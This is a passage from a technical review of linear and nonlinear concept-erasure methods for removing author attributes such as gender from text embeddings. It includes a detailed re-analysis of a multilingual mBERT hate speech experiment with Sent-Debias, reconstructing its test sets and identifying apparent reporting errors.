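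They tested one direction per layer on sentences such as "___ is a professor", with 320 occupations. The average gap between the log probabilities of "he" and "she" fell from 1.98 to 0.36 with DensRay and to 0.42 with PCA. BERT's average score on the GLUE tasks barely changed with DensRay, from 70.78 to 70.75, and fell to 70.37 with PCA. But the labels in this experiment belong to words such as "father" and "sister", not to authors. For the invented tweets, DensRay with these labels would find a direction close to (1, 0) and would not remove the author's gender.

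SAL applies a similar calculation to any labelled texts. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, represent each text by its embedding x and its attribute label by a vector z, and assume that both average to zero. SAL then has three steps:

1. Calculate the covariance matrix between embeddings and labels, Ω = (1/n) Σ xzᵀ.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, Ω = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in embedding space, in order of how strongly they covary with the labels.
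3. Remove the first k of these directions from every embedding.

If z is +1 for men and −1 for women, Ω has a single column. When the groups are equally large, this column is half the difference between the group averages. For the four tweets it is (0, 2), so SAL erases the direction (0, 1) in one step. Five age groups give at most four directions, because the group averages can differ from the overall average in at most four independent ways.

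One result from Shao, Ziser and Cohen seems to contradict this. When they removed one direction from word embeddings, a linear classifier still predicted gender perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 50.2% only after they removed two. This is probably because they used a two-number label, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and did not subtract the averages first. Ω then contains the two group averages, and its strongest direction can be whatever all the words have in common, with gender second. As with Sent-Debias, what the first direction represents can depend on how the data are centred.

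SAL is fast and needs few labels. On biographies encoded with BERT, it took 0.35 seconds, while INLP took 35 minutes. In a sentiment task with 100,000 training tweets, only 5,000 of which were labelled for the author's ethnicity, INLP lowered accuracy from 76% to 57%, while SAL left it at 76%. Needing few labels would be useful in languages with little labelled data, but Shao, Ziser and Cohen tested only English, and they warn that SAL may remove information that a task needs in languages where words change form a lot.

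### When can no linear classifier recover the attribute?

Linear erasure succeeds when no linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower expected loss than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when every group has the same average embedding, or equivalently, when the covariance between embeddings and labels is zero. The result holds for any convex loss function, including the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise.

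One direction of the proof assumes that all groups have the same average embedding. A linear classifier then gives every group the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing each member's score with that average can't increase the average loss on any group, so the classifier can't do better than one that gives everyone the average score.

For a binary attribute, then, erasing one direction is enough if it is the difference between the averages. This helps explain why INLP needs so many rounds. A classifier's weights usually point in a different direction, and erasing that direction brings the averages closer without making them equal. The theorem also guarantees that SAL works if it removes all the directions that covary with the labels.

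Many projections make the averages equal, and LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues propose, is the one that changes the embeddings least on average. For two groups, it reduces to

x′ = x − (δᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀC⁻¹δ) δ

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average, and C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Because of C⁻¹, LEACE takes correlations between dimensions into account. SAL sets the second number of all four tweets to zero, for an average squared change of 5. LEACE sets it equal to the first number instead, so the tweets end up at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). Men's and women's tweets still coincide, but the average squared change is only 4.

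Three studies applied these methods to English biographies encoded with BERT, where the task was to predict each person's occupation. The TPR gap is the root mean square, over 28 occupations, of the difference in true positive rate between men and women.

| Study and method | Accuracy, % | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues, INLP | 80.9 → 75.2 | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| Shao, Ziser and Cohen, INLP | 80 → 69 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
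| Shao, Ziser and Cohen, SAL with two directions | 80 → 78 | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| Belrose and colleagues, LEACE, same classifier | 79.3 → 77.3 | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| Belrose and colleagues, LEACE, retrained classifier | 79.3 → 78.1 | 0.198 → 0.158 |

SAL and LEACE lower accuracy by about two points, and INLP lowers it by about six to eleven. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the occupation classifier on the erased embeddings (last row), accuracy recovered slightly, but most of the TPR gap came back, even though no linear classifier should have been able to predict gender from them.

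### IMSAE: erase across several languages

With labelled texts in several languages, the simplest approach is to pool them and run SAL once. For a binary attribute, this gives only one direction for all the languages together, which may not be the right one for any of them. Suppose that gender lies along the first dimension in English and the second in Spanish:

| Author | Embedding | After pooled erasure |
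|---|---|---|
| English-speaking man | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| English-speaking woman | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Spanish-speaking man | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Spanish-speaking woman | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

The pooled difference between men and women points along (1, 1). Removing this direction gives men and women the same average overall, and no linear classifier trained on both languages can beat guessing. But within English or Spanish alone, a linear classifier still separates men from women perfectly. The remaining signals have opposite signs in the two languages, so they cancel only when the data is pooled.

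*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies images divided by task label. It proves that if an attribute's direction differs between two classes, erasing a single direction leaves a signal of the attribute in at least one of them. The same algebra applies if the two classes are languages.

IMSAE, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2025 as an extension of SAL, works through a list of language subsets, which may overlap. It starts with a projection matrix P that changes nothing and repeats three steps for each subset:

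1. Add up xzᵀ over all labelled texts in the subset to get Ω.
2. Multiply Ω by P, which takes out the directions that IMSAE has already erased.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to the result, and update P so that it also erases the strongest remaining direction or directions.

The list can include every possible subset, so three languages give seven: each language alone, each pair, and all three together. In the example above, IMSAE first erases (1, 1) using both languages. It then uses English alone to find the remaining difference, along (1, −1), and erases that too. This removes all the gender signal from both languages but erases two dimensions instead of one.

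The order of the subsets could matter, because each step depends on what the earlier ones removed. Shao and colleagues tried starting with all languages together and starting with individual languages, and got similar results. They suggest that the main bias directions are stable regardless of order.

When a binary attribute is coded as one number, a subset's Ω is the sum of its languages' Ωs, so its direction lies in the space spanned by the single-language directions. If the list includes every language on its own, IMSAE erases that whole space, whatever the order. This removes at most one dimension per language, and larger subsets add no new directions. An implementation that must remove a direction at every step would delete arbitrary ones once that space is gone.

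Shao and colleagues also designed IMSAE to work on target languages that have no labelled texts. For this, they assume that all languages share one embedding space, in which each language's average embedding for texts with the same underlying content is a weighted combination of the same few prototype vectors. They also assume that, given that content, the embedding carries no further information about the attribute. An unseen language's bias direction is then a combination of the same prototype vectors, and erasing enough of them should remove it. However, if the unseen language has a gender direction outside the space that the source languages span, IMSAE will leave part of it in place.

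### What linear erasure does not guarantee

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. If men's embeddings lie at −2 and 2 on some line and women's at −1 and 1, both groups average zero and linear erasure has nothing to remove. But a neural network can learn the rule "more than 1.5 away from zero", which identifies the men every time.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found this kind of leftover information in word embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had debiased with word lists. They took the 5,000 most gender-biased words in the original embeddings and trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier predicted the original bias of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before debiasing. Words such as "nurse" and "receptionist" no longer leaned towards "she" but were still close to each other. Some of this information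 may have been linear, since the word-list method doesn't make the group averages equal.

INLP and SAL can both leave information about an attribute that nonlinear classifiers can recover. Ravfogel and colleagues found that 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender for 85.0% of the words. Another kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that an attribute has been erased. When Shao, Ziser and Cohen removed up to 30 directions with SAL, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender.

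The guarantee also applies only to the texts used to estimate the averages. The averages may differ again in new texts or in another language. Even if they match overall, they may differ among biographies of nurses or among hateful tweets. To reduce this problem, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation.

Erasure can even cause a TPR gap. Suppose that 40% of one group's tweets are hateful and 10% of another's, and that in both groups hateful tweets score one point higher on average than harmless ones. If the groups don't otherwise differ, the first group's average score is 0.3 points higher. Linear erasure makes the two averages equal, so the first group's hateful tweets must then score 0.3 points lower on average than the second group's. With the same cut-off for everyone, the classifier will tend to miss more of the first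 group's hateful tweets.

He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the attribute and the task label are associated and a linear classifier can still do the task. In that case, linear erasure can't hide the attribute both overall and within each class. They propose a variant of LEACE that removes only the differences within each class. In their chest X-ray experiments, the variant recovered most of the task performance that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE. It requires texts or images labelled with both the task and the attribute.

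### What stronger erasure costs

Hiding an attribute from nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones usually requires removing more information from the embeddings. As an extreme example, *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that replacing every embedding with random numbers erases any attribute perfectly, but this leaves no information for the task. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless its users know in detail how the data were generated.

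*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that removing a few dimensions can make an attribute much harder to recover, but that strong erasure often requires removing a large subspace. In its experiments, removing more dimensions beyond a certain point made the attribute only slightly harder to recover and significantly harmed task performance.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, got closer to complete erasure on English text with a method called Obliviator. It repeatedly trains a small network to transform the embeddings so that a measure of their statistical dependence on the attribute, including nonlinear dependence, falls. The training also preserves their dependence on the task labels or, if there are none, on the original embeddings. In the main comparisons on BERT, the best earlier methods left the attribute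 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance, while Obliviator brought its predictability close to chance.

The loss of accuracy from erasure varied with the data and the model. Akbari and colleagues removed information about race from tweets with little loss of accuracy on two tasks when they used task labels. The loss was more noticeable without task labels and with a frozen encoder, and it grew when they strengthened the association between race and sentiment in the data. On the biographies, erasure reduced accuracy less with Llama and DeepSeek than with BERT. They erased gender completely with only a mild loss of accuracy when they used DeepSeek and task labels, so at least some of the loss on BERT comes from how that model mixes gender with occupation.

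*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an experiment that varied this mixing by making one component of the data increasingly dependent on the attribute. The attribute stayed hidden throughout. Components unrelated to the attribute remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the overlapping component became steadily harder to recover as the dependence grew.

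## What happened when Sent-Debias was applied to hate speech detection in five languages?

The main test of Sent-Debias outside English is an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who compared mBERT hate speech classifiers with and without the method on tweets in five languages. With Sent-Debias, the English classifier worked as well as before. The Italian, Spanish and Portuguese classifiers almost stopped flagging hate speech, which also lowered most of their bias scores. The printed Polish scores look even worse, but they probably don't come from Polish tweets.

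### The tweets and their authors

Huang and colleagues built the corpus from tweets already labeled for hate speech. The source collections used different label sets, so the researchers reduced each label to a yes or no.

| Language | Tweets | Authors | Hate speech, % | Average length, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83,077 | 64,067 | 37.0 | 20.1 |
| Italian | 5,671 | 3,810 | 19.5 | 19.7 |
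| Polish | 10,919 | 86 | 8.9 | 14.3 |
| Portuguese | 1,852 | 600 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Spanish | 4,831 | 4,600 | 39.7 | 19.2 |

English makes up 78% of the tweets. The Portuguese part contains only about 380 hateful tweets, which have to be split between training and testing the classifier. Polish has more tweets than Italian, Spanish or Portuguese but only 86 authors, because that collection concentrates on popular accounts. Each account contributes 127 tweets on average, so comparing Polish men and women means comparing a few dozen people.

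Each author has four attributes: age, gender, race and country. Huang and colleagues inferred them from the author's profile and had crowd workers check the results. The experiments divide each attribute into two groups: male and female, white and nonwhite, at or below the median age and above it, and inside and outside the main country, which for English is the United States. Some inferred attributes will be wrong. If the errors are random, they mix the two groups and make any real difference in treatment look smaller than it is.

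### How Lin and colleagues ran the experiment

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT for ten passes over the training data. They cut off every tweet after 32 tokens, which probably removed the end of some tweets because mBERT splits many words into several tokens. They used one fixed random seed, so each set of scores comes from a single training run.

The two baselines without debiasing were a separate classifier for each language and a joint classifier trained on all five. They also tried two forms of adversarial training, FGM and PGD, which add small disturbances to the encoder's representations during training. FGM calculates each disturbance in one step, and PGD refines it over several. The last method they compared was their own contrastive method.

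They describe the Sent-Debias baseline in a single sentence that credits Liang and colleagues. It leaves out which word lists they used and in what language, how many directions they removed, how they centred the embeddings, and whether they trained on one language at a time or on all five.

### Four ways to measure unfairness

All four measures are better when lower. MED, the monolingual equality difference described earlier, has this formula for a language l:

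MED = Σ_d |FPR_{l,d} − FPR_l|

Here d runs over the groups, such as men and women, and FPR is the false positive rate. When two groups cover everyone, the overall rate lies between the two group rates, so its distances from them add up to the difference between them. An MED of 0.05 therefore means the classifier flags five more of every hundred harmless tweets in one group than in the other.

The multilingual equality difference (MUED) uses the same formula after pooling the tweets of all languages:

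MUED = Σ_d |FPR_d − FPR|

Pooling languages can create a gap between men and women that doesn't exist in any single language. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless English tweets and 30% of harmless Spanish ones, with the same rates for men and women, so that MED is zero in both languages. If men wrote 100 of the harmless English tweets and 20 of the Spanish ones, and women wrote 100 of the English and 80 of the Spanish, the pooled rates are 9.2% for men and 16.1% for women, and MUED is 0.069. Pooling can also hide gaps if men fare worse in one language and women in another.

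The multilingual equality performance difference (MEPD) ignores authors and asks whether the classifier works equally well in every language. F_l is the macro-F in language l and F̄ is the average over the languages:

MEPD = (1/5) Σ_l |F_l − F̄|

Lin and colleagues print this formula without the division by five, but their values for the joint classifier include it.

Strategy destructiveness (SD) measures whether debiasing one attribute makes the others worse. It takes the change in average MED on each of the other attributes, counts any fall as zero, and averages the results:

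SD = (1/|O|) Σ_o max(MED_o,new − MED_o,old, 0)

where O is the set of other attributes. The published formula has "min" in place of "max", which would count only the improvements. The published values fit "max".

MED, MUED and SD depend only on false positive rates, so a classifier can miss far more of the hateful tweets by one group than by the other without changing these metrics. Missed hate speech lowers macro-F and can therefore change MEPD, but MEPD doesn't compare groups of authors.

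### The results for age

The table shows the joint classifier's scores before the arrow and the scores with Sent-Debias after it. Accuracy and macro-F are percentages.

| Language | Accuracy | Macro-F | AUC | MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.22 → 89.84 | 85.13 → 87.23 | 0.9247 → 0.8983 | 0.0583 → 0.1128 |
| Italian | 72.43 → 70.24 | 65.17 → 49.33 | 0.7224 → 0.4970 | 0.0554 → 0.0201 |
| Spanish | 71.85 → 60.22 | 71.58 → 39.42 | 0.8016 → 0.4872 | 0.0284 → 0.0063 |
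| Polish | 87.48 → 58.25 | 64.40 → 37.57 | 0.7431 → 0.3512 | 0.0012 → 0.0201 |
| Portuguese | 61.40 → 58.95 | 54.79 → 40.73 | 0.5996 → 0.3860 | 0.1792 → 0.0204 |
| Average | 76.28 → 67.50 | 68.21 → 50.86 | 0.7583 → 0.5239 | 0.0645 → 0.0359 |

In English, Sent-Debias had the highest accuracy and macro-F of any method in the experiment. In the other four languages, macro-F fell by 14 to 32 points and AUC ended up at or below chance. Much of this decline would not be visible from accuracy alone, which fell by only about two points in Italian and Portuguese.

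The English AUC of 0.8983 for Sent-Debias is probably a copying error. It fell while accuracy rose, and it has the same digits as the weighted F-score printed next to it, 89.83. Every other method in the table has an English AUC between 0.92 and 0.94.

Sent-Debias cut the average MED for age by almost half, making it the fairest method by this measure, but the improvement came entirely from Portuguese, which has the smallest test set. Across the other four languages, the average MED rose from 0.036 to 0.040. In English, the only language where the classifier still worked, the gap between age groups almost doubled.

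MUED gives a different verdict from the average MED because it counts tweets rather than languages, and most of the tweets are English. It rose from 0.0306 to 0.0774. The full comparison, averaged over the five languages, looks like this:

| Method | Macro-F | AUC | MED | MUED | MEPD | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 70.02 | 0.7822 | 0.0919 | – | – | – |
| Joint classifier | 68.21 | 0.7583 | 0.0645 | 0.0306 | 0.0811 | – |
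| FGM | 68.27 | 0.8066 | 0.0562 | 0.0472 | 0.0709 | 0.0383 |
| PGD | 69.07 | 0.7998 | 0.1293 | 0.0358 | 0.0647 | 0.0255 |
| Sent-Debias | 50.86 | 0.5239 | 0.0359 | 0.0774 | 0.0997 | 0.0007 |

Sent-Debias has by far the worst macro-F and AUC but the best MED and SD. Its MEPD should be worse than the 0.0997 shown in the table, because its macro-F scores in the five languages give 0.1455. The same calculation reproduces the joint classifier's 0.0811 exactly. By either figure, Sent-Debias increased the inequality between languages.

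### Gender, race and country

| Measure | Gender | Race | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| MED, English | 0.0583 → 0.0557 | 0.0562 → 0.0528 | 0.0431 → 0.0583 |
| MED, Italian | 0.0554 → 0.0354 | – | – |
| MED, Spanish | 0.0284 → 0.0102 | 0.0231 → 0.0165 | 0.0395 → 0.0011 |
| MED, Polish | 0.0012 → 0.0208 | – | – |
| MED, Portuguese | 0.1792 → 0.0208 | 0.0042 → 0.0208 | 0.0861 → 0.0204 |
| MED, average | 0.0645 → 0.0286 | 0.0278 → 0.0300 | 0.0562 → 0.0266 |
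| MUED | 0.0126 → 0.0774 | 0.0540 → 0.0286 | 0.0059 → 0.0343 |

For gender and country, as for age, the average MED fell by about half and MUED rose severalfold. For race, however, the average MED rose slightly and MUED fell by almost half. In English, MED barely changed for gender and race and rose for country. In Spanish, MED fell for every attribute.

Lin and colleagues present these as four debiasing experiments, one for each attribute, but the accuracy, F-scores and AUC of Sent-Debias are identical to the last digit in all four. Removing an age direction and removing a gender direction should affect a classifier at least slightly differently, so they seem to have trained one debiased classifier and measured it against four attributes. The SD values also suggest this. When the target is age, the other attributes are gender, race and country, and only race got worse, by 0.0022. A third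 of that is 0.0007, which is the SD they report. This calculation is valid only if the classifier debiased for age is also the one in the other three tables.

It is therefore unclear which attribute's direction they removed. Liang and colleagues published word lists for gender and religion, and neither list separates older authors from younger ones or Americans from foreigners. If they used these lists, the falls in MED for age and country would be side effects of removing a different attribute's direction.

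The joint classifier's MED figures for age and gender also look like copies, because they are identical in all five languages. Its MUED differs between the two attributes, and the separate classifiers have quite different MEDs for each, such as 0.0225 for age and 0.1405 for gender in Italian. At least one of the joint classifier's two MED columns must be wrong, so the near-doubling of the English age gap is uncertain. Compared with the separate English classifier's age gap of 0.0982, the rise to 0.1128 is modest. The fall in the average MED doesn't depend on the suspect figures, because the separate classifiers averaged 0.0919 for age and 0.1114 for gender, both well above Sent-Debias.

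Sent-Debias also has the same MUED, 0.0774, for age and gender. The figure is more plausible for age, since English alone has an age gap of 0.1128. For gender, it exceeds the largest gap in any single language, 0.0557. Pooling can produce this only if men and women are distributed very differently across the languages or if the missing Polish results are unusual. The claim that Sent-Debias made pooled gender bias six times worse should probably be set aside.

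### What a constant answer would score

Lin and colleagues suspect that the low MED is misleading. They think Sent-Debias reduces the model's performance so much that the model "under-fits", assigns most tweets to the easy category and produces "false fairness". This explanation implies exact predictions that can be tested against their own scores.

If a classifier labels every tweet harmless in a set of 600 harmless and 400 hateful tweets, its accuracy is 60%. Of the tweets it labels harmless, 60% are harmless, and it identifies every harmless tweet, so its F-score for that class is 2 × 0.6 × 1 / 1.6 = 0.75. Its F-score for the hateful class is zero. Macro-F is the average of the two, 0.375. The weighted F-score, which counts each class in proportion to its size, is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

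In general, if the majority class has share p, a constant answer gives

accuracy = p

macro-F = p / (1 + p)

weighted F = 2p² / (1 + p)

A classifier that never flags anything also has a perfect MED and MUED. If it gives every tweet the same score, its AUC is 0.5.

In the Spanish corpus, 60.3% of tweets are harmless. A constant answer would have an accuracy of 60.3% and a macro-F of 37.6%, and Sent-Debias scored 60.22% and 39.42%. That is a close match. The other languages don't match at all if one uses the corpus shares:

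| Language | Constant answer, accuracy | Sent-Debias, accuracy | Constant answer, macro-F | Sent-Debias, macro-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 80.5 | 70.24 | 44.6 | 49.33 |
| Spanish | 60.3 | 60.22 | 37.6 | 39.42 |
| Polish | 91.1 | 58.25 | 47.7 | 37.57 |
| Portuguese | 79.5 | 58.95 | 44.3 | 40.73 |

The most striking result was in Polish, where the debiased classifier labeled 58% of tweets correctly. If the test tweets had the same share of hate speech as the whole corpus, always answering "harmless" would get about 91% right, and a preference for the majority class couldn't explain the classifier's much lower score. But the test tweets have a different share, so this comparison doesn't rule out that explanation.

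### Reconstructing the test sets

Accuracy, macro-F and weighted F together contain enough information to recover the share of hateful tweets in a test set. Let e be the share of wrong decisions, and let s be the share of tweets that are hateful plus the share that the classifier flags. An F-score is twice the number of correct assignments to a class, divided by the real members of the class plus the tweets assigned to it. This gives

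F_hateful = 1 − e/s

F_harmless = 1 − e/(2 − s)

and the average of the two is

macro-F = 1 − e / (s(2 − s))

Accuracy gives e, macro-F then gives s, and s gives both F-scores. The weighted F-score lies somewhere between them, and its position reveals the share of each class. (The equation for s has a second solution, which only swaps the two classes.)

For the joint classifier in Portuguese, e is 0.386 and macro-F is 0.5479, so s is 0.618. The F-scores are 0.375 for hateful tweets and 0.721 for harmless ones. With these scores, a weighted F of 0.5849 is possible only if 39.3% of the test tweets are hateful, almost twice the 20.5% in the corpus. The results for the separate classifier, FGM and PGD imply the same percentage.

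The size of each test set follows from the accuracies, which have to be a whole number of tweets divided by the total. All the Portuguese accuracies fit 285 tweets. For example, 61.40% is 175 of 285 and 68.42% is 195 of 285. With the size and the share of hateful tweets, one can work out how many tweets each classifier flagged and how many of those flags were right:

| Language | Test tweets | Hateful | Joint classifier: flagged (correctly) | Sent-Debias: flagged (correctly) |
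|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 867 | 238 | 233 (116) | 72 (26) |
| Spanish | 739 | 288 | 378 (229) | 18 (6) |
| Portuguese | 285 | 112 | 64 (33) | 15 (5) |

These counts reproduce the printed accuracy, macro-F and weighted F in every row. Across the three languages, the joint classifier found 378 of the 638 hateful tweets and Sent-Debias found 37.

It is unclear why the share of hate speech in the test sets differs so much from the share in the corpus. A random sample of 285 Portuguese tweets should contain about 58 hateful ones, but the test set contains 112, far more than chance would produce. In English, about 27.5% of the test set is hateful, compared with 37% of the corpus. Published figures for the corpus also disagree. Huang (2022), in *Easy Adaptation to Mitigate Gender Bias in Multilingual Text Classification*, lists the same number of Portuguese and Spanish tweets as the original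 but gives 22.2% and 35.7% as hateful, instead of 20.5% and 39.7%. Lin and colleagues may have used a different version of the data or a split that wasn't random.

### How well "false fairness" fits

With the right test sets, constant prediction explains most of what happened in Spanish and Portuguese.

| Language | Constant answer, accuracy | Sent-Debias, accuracy | Constant answer, macro-F | Sent-Debias, macro-F |
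|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 72.5 | 70.24 | 42.0 | 49.33 |
| Spanish | 61.0 | 60.22 | 37.9 | 39.42 |
| Portuguese | 60.7 | 58.95 | 37.8 | 40.73 |

In Spanish, the debiased classifier flagged 18 of 739 tweets as hateful, and 12 of those flags were wrong. It missed 282 of the 288 hateful tweets. In Portuguese, it flagged 15 of 285 tweets, and 10 of those flags were wrong. In both languages, its accuracy was slightly lower than if it had never flagged a tweet, because most of its flags were wrong.

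Italian fits this pattern less well because the classifier, though bad, didn't give every tweet the same label. It flagged 72 tweets, about one in twelve, and its macro-F was seven points above that of a constant answer. Of the flagged tweets, 36% were hateful, compared with 27% of all the Italian test tweets, so it did a little better than flagging at random.

Without Sent-Debias, the joint classifier labeled 628 Italian tweets correctly, one fewer than if it had given every tweet the same label, and 175 Portuguese tweets, two more than that baseline. It found 49% of the hateful tweets in Italian and 29% in Portuguese, but it also wrongly flagged many others. Of the three languages, it was clearly useful only in Spanish, where it found 80% of the hateful tweets and its accuracy was 11 points above the same baseline. Sent-Debias could therefore reduce performance much more in Spanish than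 in Portuguese.

A low false positive rate limits how large MED can be. If two groups wrote equal numbers of harmless tweets, the gap between their false positive rates can be at most twice the overall rate. It reaches that limit only when all the false positives come from one group. The joint classifier wrongly flagged 33% of harmless Spanish tweets, compared with 2.7% after Sent-Debias. The largest possible Spanish MED therefore fell from 0.66 to about 0.05, regardless of what the classifier had learned about age or gender.

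The remaining gaps are too small to interpret. With 451 harmless Spanish tweets in two equal groups, moving one false alarm from one group to the other changes MED by about 0.009, which is more than the age gap of 0.0063. In Portuguese, one false alarm changes MED by about 0.023, and the reported gaps are all around 0.020. The large Portuguese improvement for age accounts for the entire fall in the average, but a single tweet could double or eliminate the gap that remains.

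Relative to the false positive rate, the disparity didn't shrink consistently. In Spanish, the joint classifier's age gap of 0.0284 was about a twelfth of its false positive rate, while the gap with Sent-Debias was about a quarter of a much lower rate. With only 12 false positives, this increase may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that Sent-Debias made the classifier treat age groups more alike.

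The drop in false alarms benefits people who post harmless tweets. In Spanish, the number of harmless tweets flagged fell from 149 to 12. But switching the classifier off would have prevented all 149 false alarms, so the drop alone doesn't show that the classifier got better at detecting hate speech.

The English classifier worked, so its scores on the same measures provide a comparison. With Sent-Debias, it found about 81% of hateful tweets, up from 78%, and its false positive rate fell from 7.7% to 6.9%. That rate could still differ widely between the two age groups. If they wrote equal numbers of harmless tweets, an MED of 0.1128 means the classifier wrongly flagged about 12.5% of one group's harmless tweets and 1.3% of the other's.

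The collapse elsewhere may also explain why pooled racial bias improved. The joint classifier's false positive rate was 33% in Spanish, 19% in Italian and 18% in Portuguese, compared with 7.7% in English. If white and nonwhite authors are spread unevenly across the languages, those differences alone produce a pooled racial gap. Sent-Debias mostly removed this source of the gap, with rates between 2.7% and 7.3% in all four languages. English MED for race hardly changed, which is consistent with this explanation.

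### The Polish row

Sent-Debias's Polish scores can't come from the Polish test set. The other methods' Polish scores all fit a set of 1,638 tweets, of which 233 (14.2%) are hateful. An accuracy of 58.25% is impossible with 1,638 tweets, because 954 correct answers give 58.24% and 955 give 58.30%. The F-scores are stronger evidence. By the same calculation as before, an accuracy of 58.25, a macro-F of 37.57 and a weighted F of 45.26 require 39.3% of the tweets to be hateful.

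Spanish and Portuguese both have test sets with about that share. Spanish doesn't fit because no whole number of correct answers out of 739 gives 58.25%. A classifier that flags nine of the 285 Portuguese tweets, one of them correctly, would get 166 right and match all three scores printed in the Polish row.

The Polish and Portuguese rows seem to come from two different sets of predictions for the same Portuguese tweets, since the Polish row doesn't match the Portuguese one, in which the classifier flags 15 tweets and gets 168 right. Lin and colleagues may have trained a classifier for Polish and then scored it on the Portuguese file by mistake, as the abbreviations "pl" and "pt" are easy to confuse. They may also have scored two runs of the same classifier. Finding out which happened would require their code or predictions.

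The experiment offers no usable evidence about Sent-Debias in Polish, because the reported drop in AUC from 0.7431 to 0.3512 compares a Polish result with what is almost certainly a Portuguese one. The averages over five languages therefore count Portuguese twice and leave out Polish. The demonstrated failures are in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. A classifier that always chose the majority label on the real Polish test set would have had an accuracy of 85.8% and a macro-F of 46.2%. If Sent-Debias did collapse to that majority label in Polish, as it did in Spanish, its accuracy would have been close to the joint classifier's 87.48%.

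### Scores that point the wrong way

AUC measures how well a classifier's scores rank hateful tweets above harmless ones, which the counts don't measure. If a classifier ranks tweets well but flags almost nothing, its cut-off may be too high, and lowering it would fix the problem. That wouldn't have helped in Spanish or Italian, where AUCs of 0.4872 and 0.4970 mean that the scores ranked tweets no better than chance.

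The AUCs of 0.3860 in Portuguese and 0.3512 in the Polish row are harder to explain. With 112 hateful and 173 harmless tweets, random scores would give an AUC between about 0.43 and 0.57 95% of the time. Both values are well below that range. The classifier tended to score hateful tweets lower than harmless ones, so its scores still helped distinguish the two, but in the wrong direction. Reversing the scores would give AUCs of 0.614 and 0.649, both higher than the joint classifier's 0.5996 in Portuguese.

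Ordinary underfitting, where a classifier has learned nothing, doesn't reverse the ranking. A reversal could happen if the projection changed the embeddings so that the relation between score and label flipped for some languages, or if the classifier learned a pattern from other tweets that is reversed in these tweets. An error in calculating AUC, such as using the score for "harmless", would also reverse the ranking. The English AUC could have helped to rule out such an error, but it appears to be a copy of the weighted F-score.

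### Other mBERT results on the same tweets

In the original experiments of Huang and colleagues, BERT classifiers without debiasing also performed near chance on this corpus, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.58. Most of them had low bias scores, including the Polish classifier described earlier, which looked fair on age.

The tweets themselves do not explain the failures. Huang later trained BERT classifiers on four of the languages and averaged three runs. AUC was 92.0% in English, 79.6% in Portuguese, 73.8% in Spanish and 70.3% in Italian. Portuguese macro-F was 70.1%, compared with 54.8% for Lin and colleagues' joint classifier and 65.5% for their separate one. The test sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show that BERT can learn this task from fewer than 2,000 Portuguese tweets.

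BERT classifiers on this corpus can therefore succeed or fail depending on how they are trained, even without debiasing. Lin and colleagues ran Sent-Debias with one seed and didn't report a run of the same code without the projection. Their joint classifier is the closest comparison, but it may differ from the Sent-Debias classifier in other ways too.

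## Does a direction learned in one language remove bias in another?

Most word lists for Sent-Debias are in English, so one shortcut is to estimate the bias direction from English sentences and subtract it from sentence embeddings in every language. Whether this works depends on the angle between the English direction and the direction along which the attribute varies in the other language.

### What is left when the directions differ

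Let u be the gender direction in English and v the gender direction in Italian, both of length one. Their inner product c = ⟨u, v⟩ is the cosine of the angle between them. Subtracting the English component turns v into v − cu, which has length

√(1 − c²)

With a cosine of 0.6, the remaining length is 0.8, so 80% of the Italian gap between men and women is left. The directions have to be almost parallel before most of the gap disappears. A cosine of 0.9 still leaves 44% of it, and reducing it to 10% requires a cosine of 0.995.

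The practical effect also depends on whether anyone retrains the classifier. If a classifier keeps its existing weights along v, the gap between its scores for men and women shrinks to 1 − c² of its original size, or 0.64 in this example. A classifier trained after the projection can instead point its weights along v − cu and use all the remaining distance between the groups, which is 0.8 of the original. If the groups were far apart to begin with, that may be enough to separate them almost perfectly. The theorem of Belrose and colleagues requires the gap to be exactly zero, which happens here only if u and v lie on the same line.

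Removing more English directions helps only if they overlap with the Italian one. If the English directions are perpendicular to each other and have cosines c₁, c₂ and so on with the Italian direction, removing them leaves √(1 − c₁² − c₂² − …) of its length.

### What mBERT shares between languages

Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, measured this overlap on online biographies in English, French and Spanish. They averaged each biography's token vectors from mBERT's last layer and trained a linear classifier to predict the person's gender from the average.

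The gender classifiers transferred well between languages. On English biographies, the classifier trained in English was right 99.3% of the time, the one trained in French 98.1% and the one trained in Spanish 97.3%. Gender was harder to predict from Spanish biographies, where the English classifier was right 84.0% of the time and the Spanish one 86.0%.

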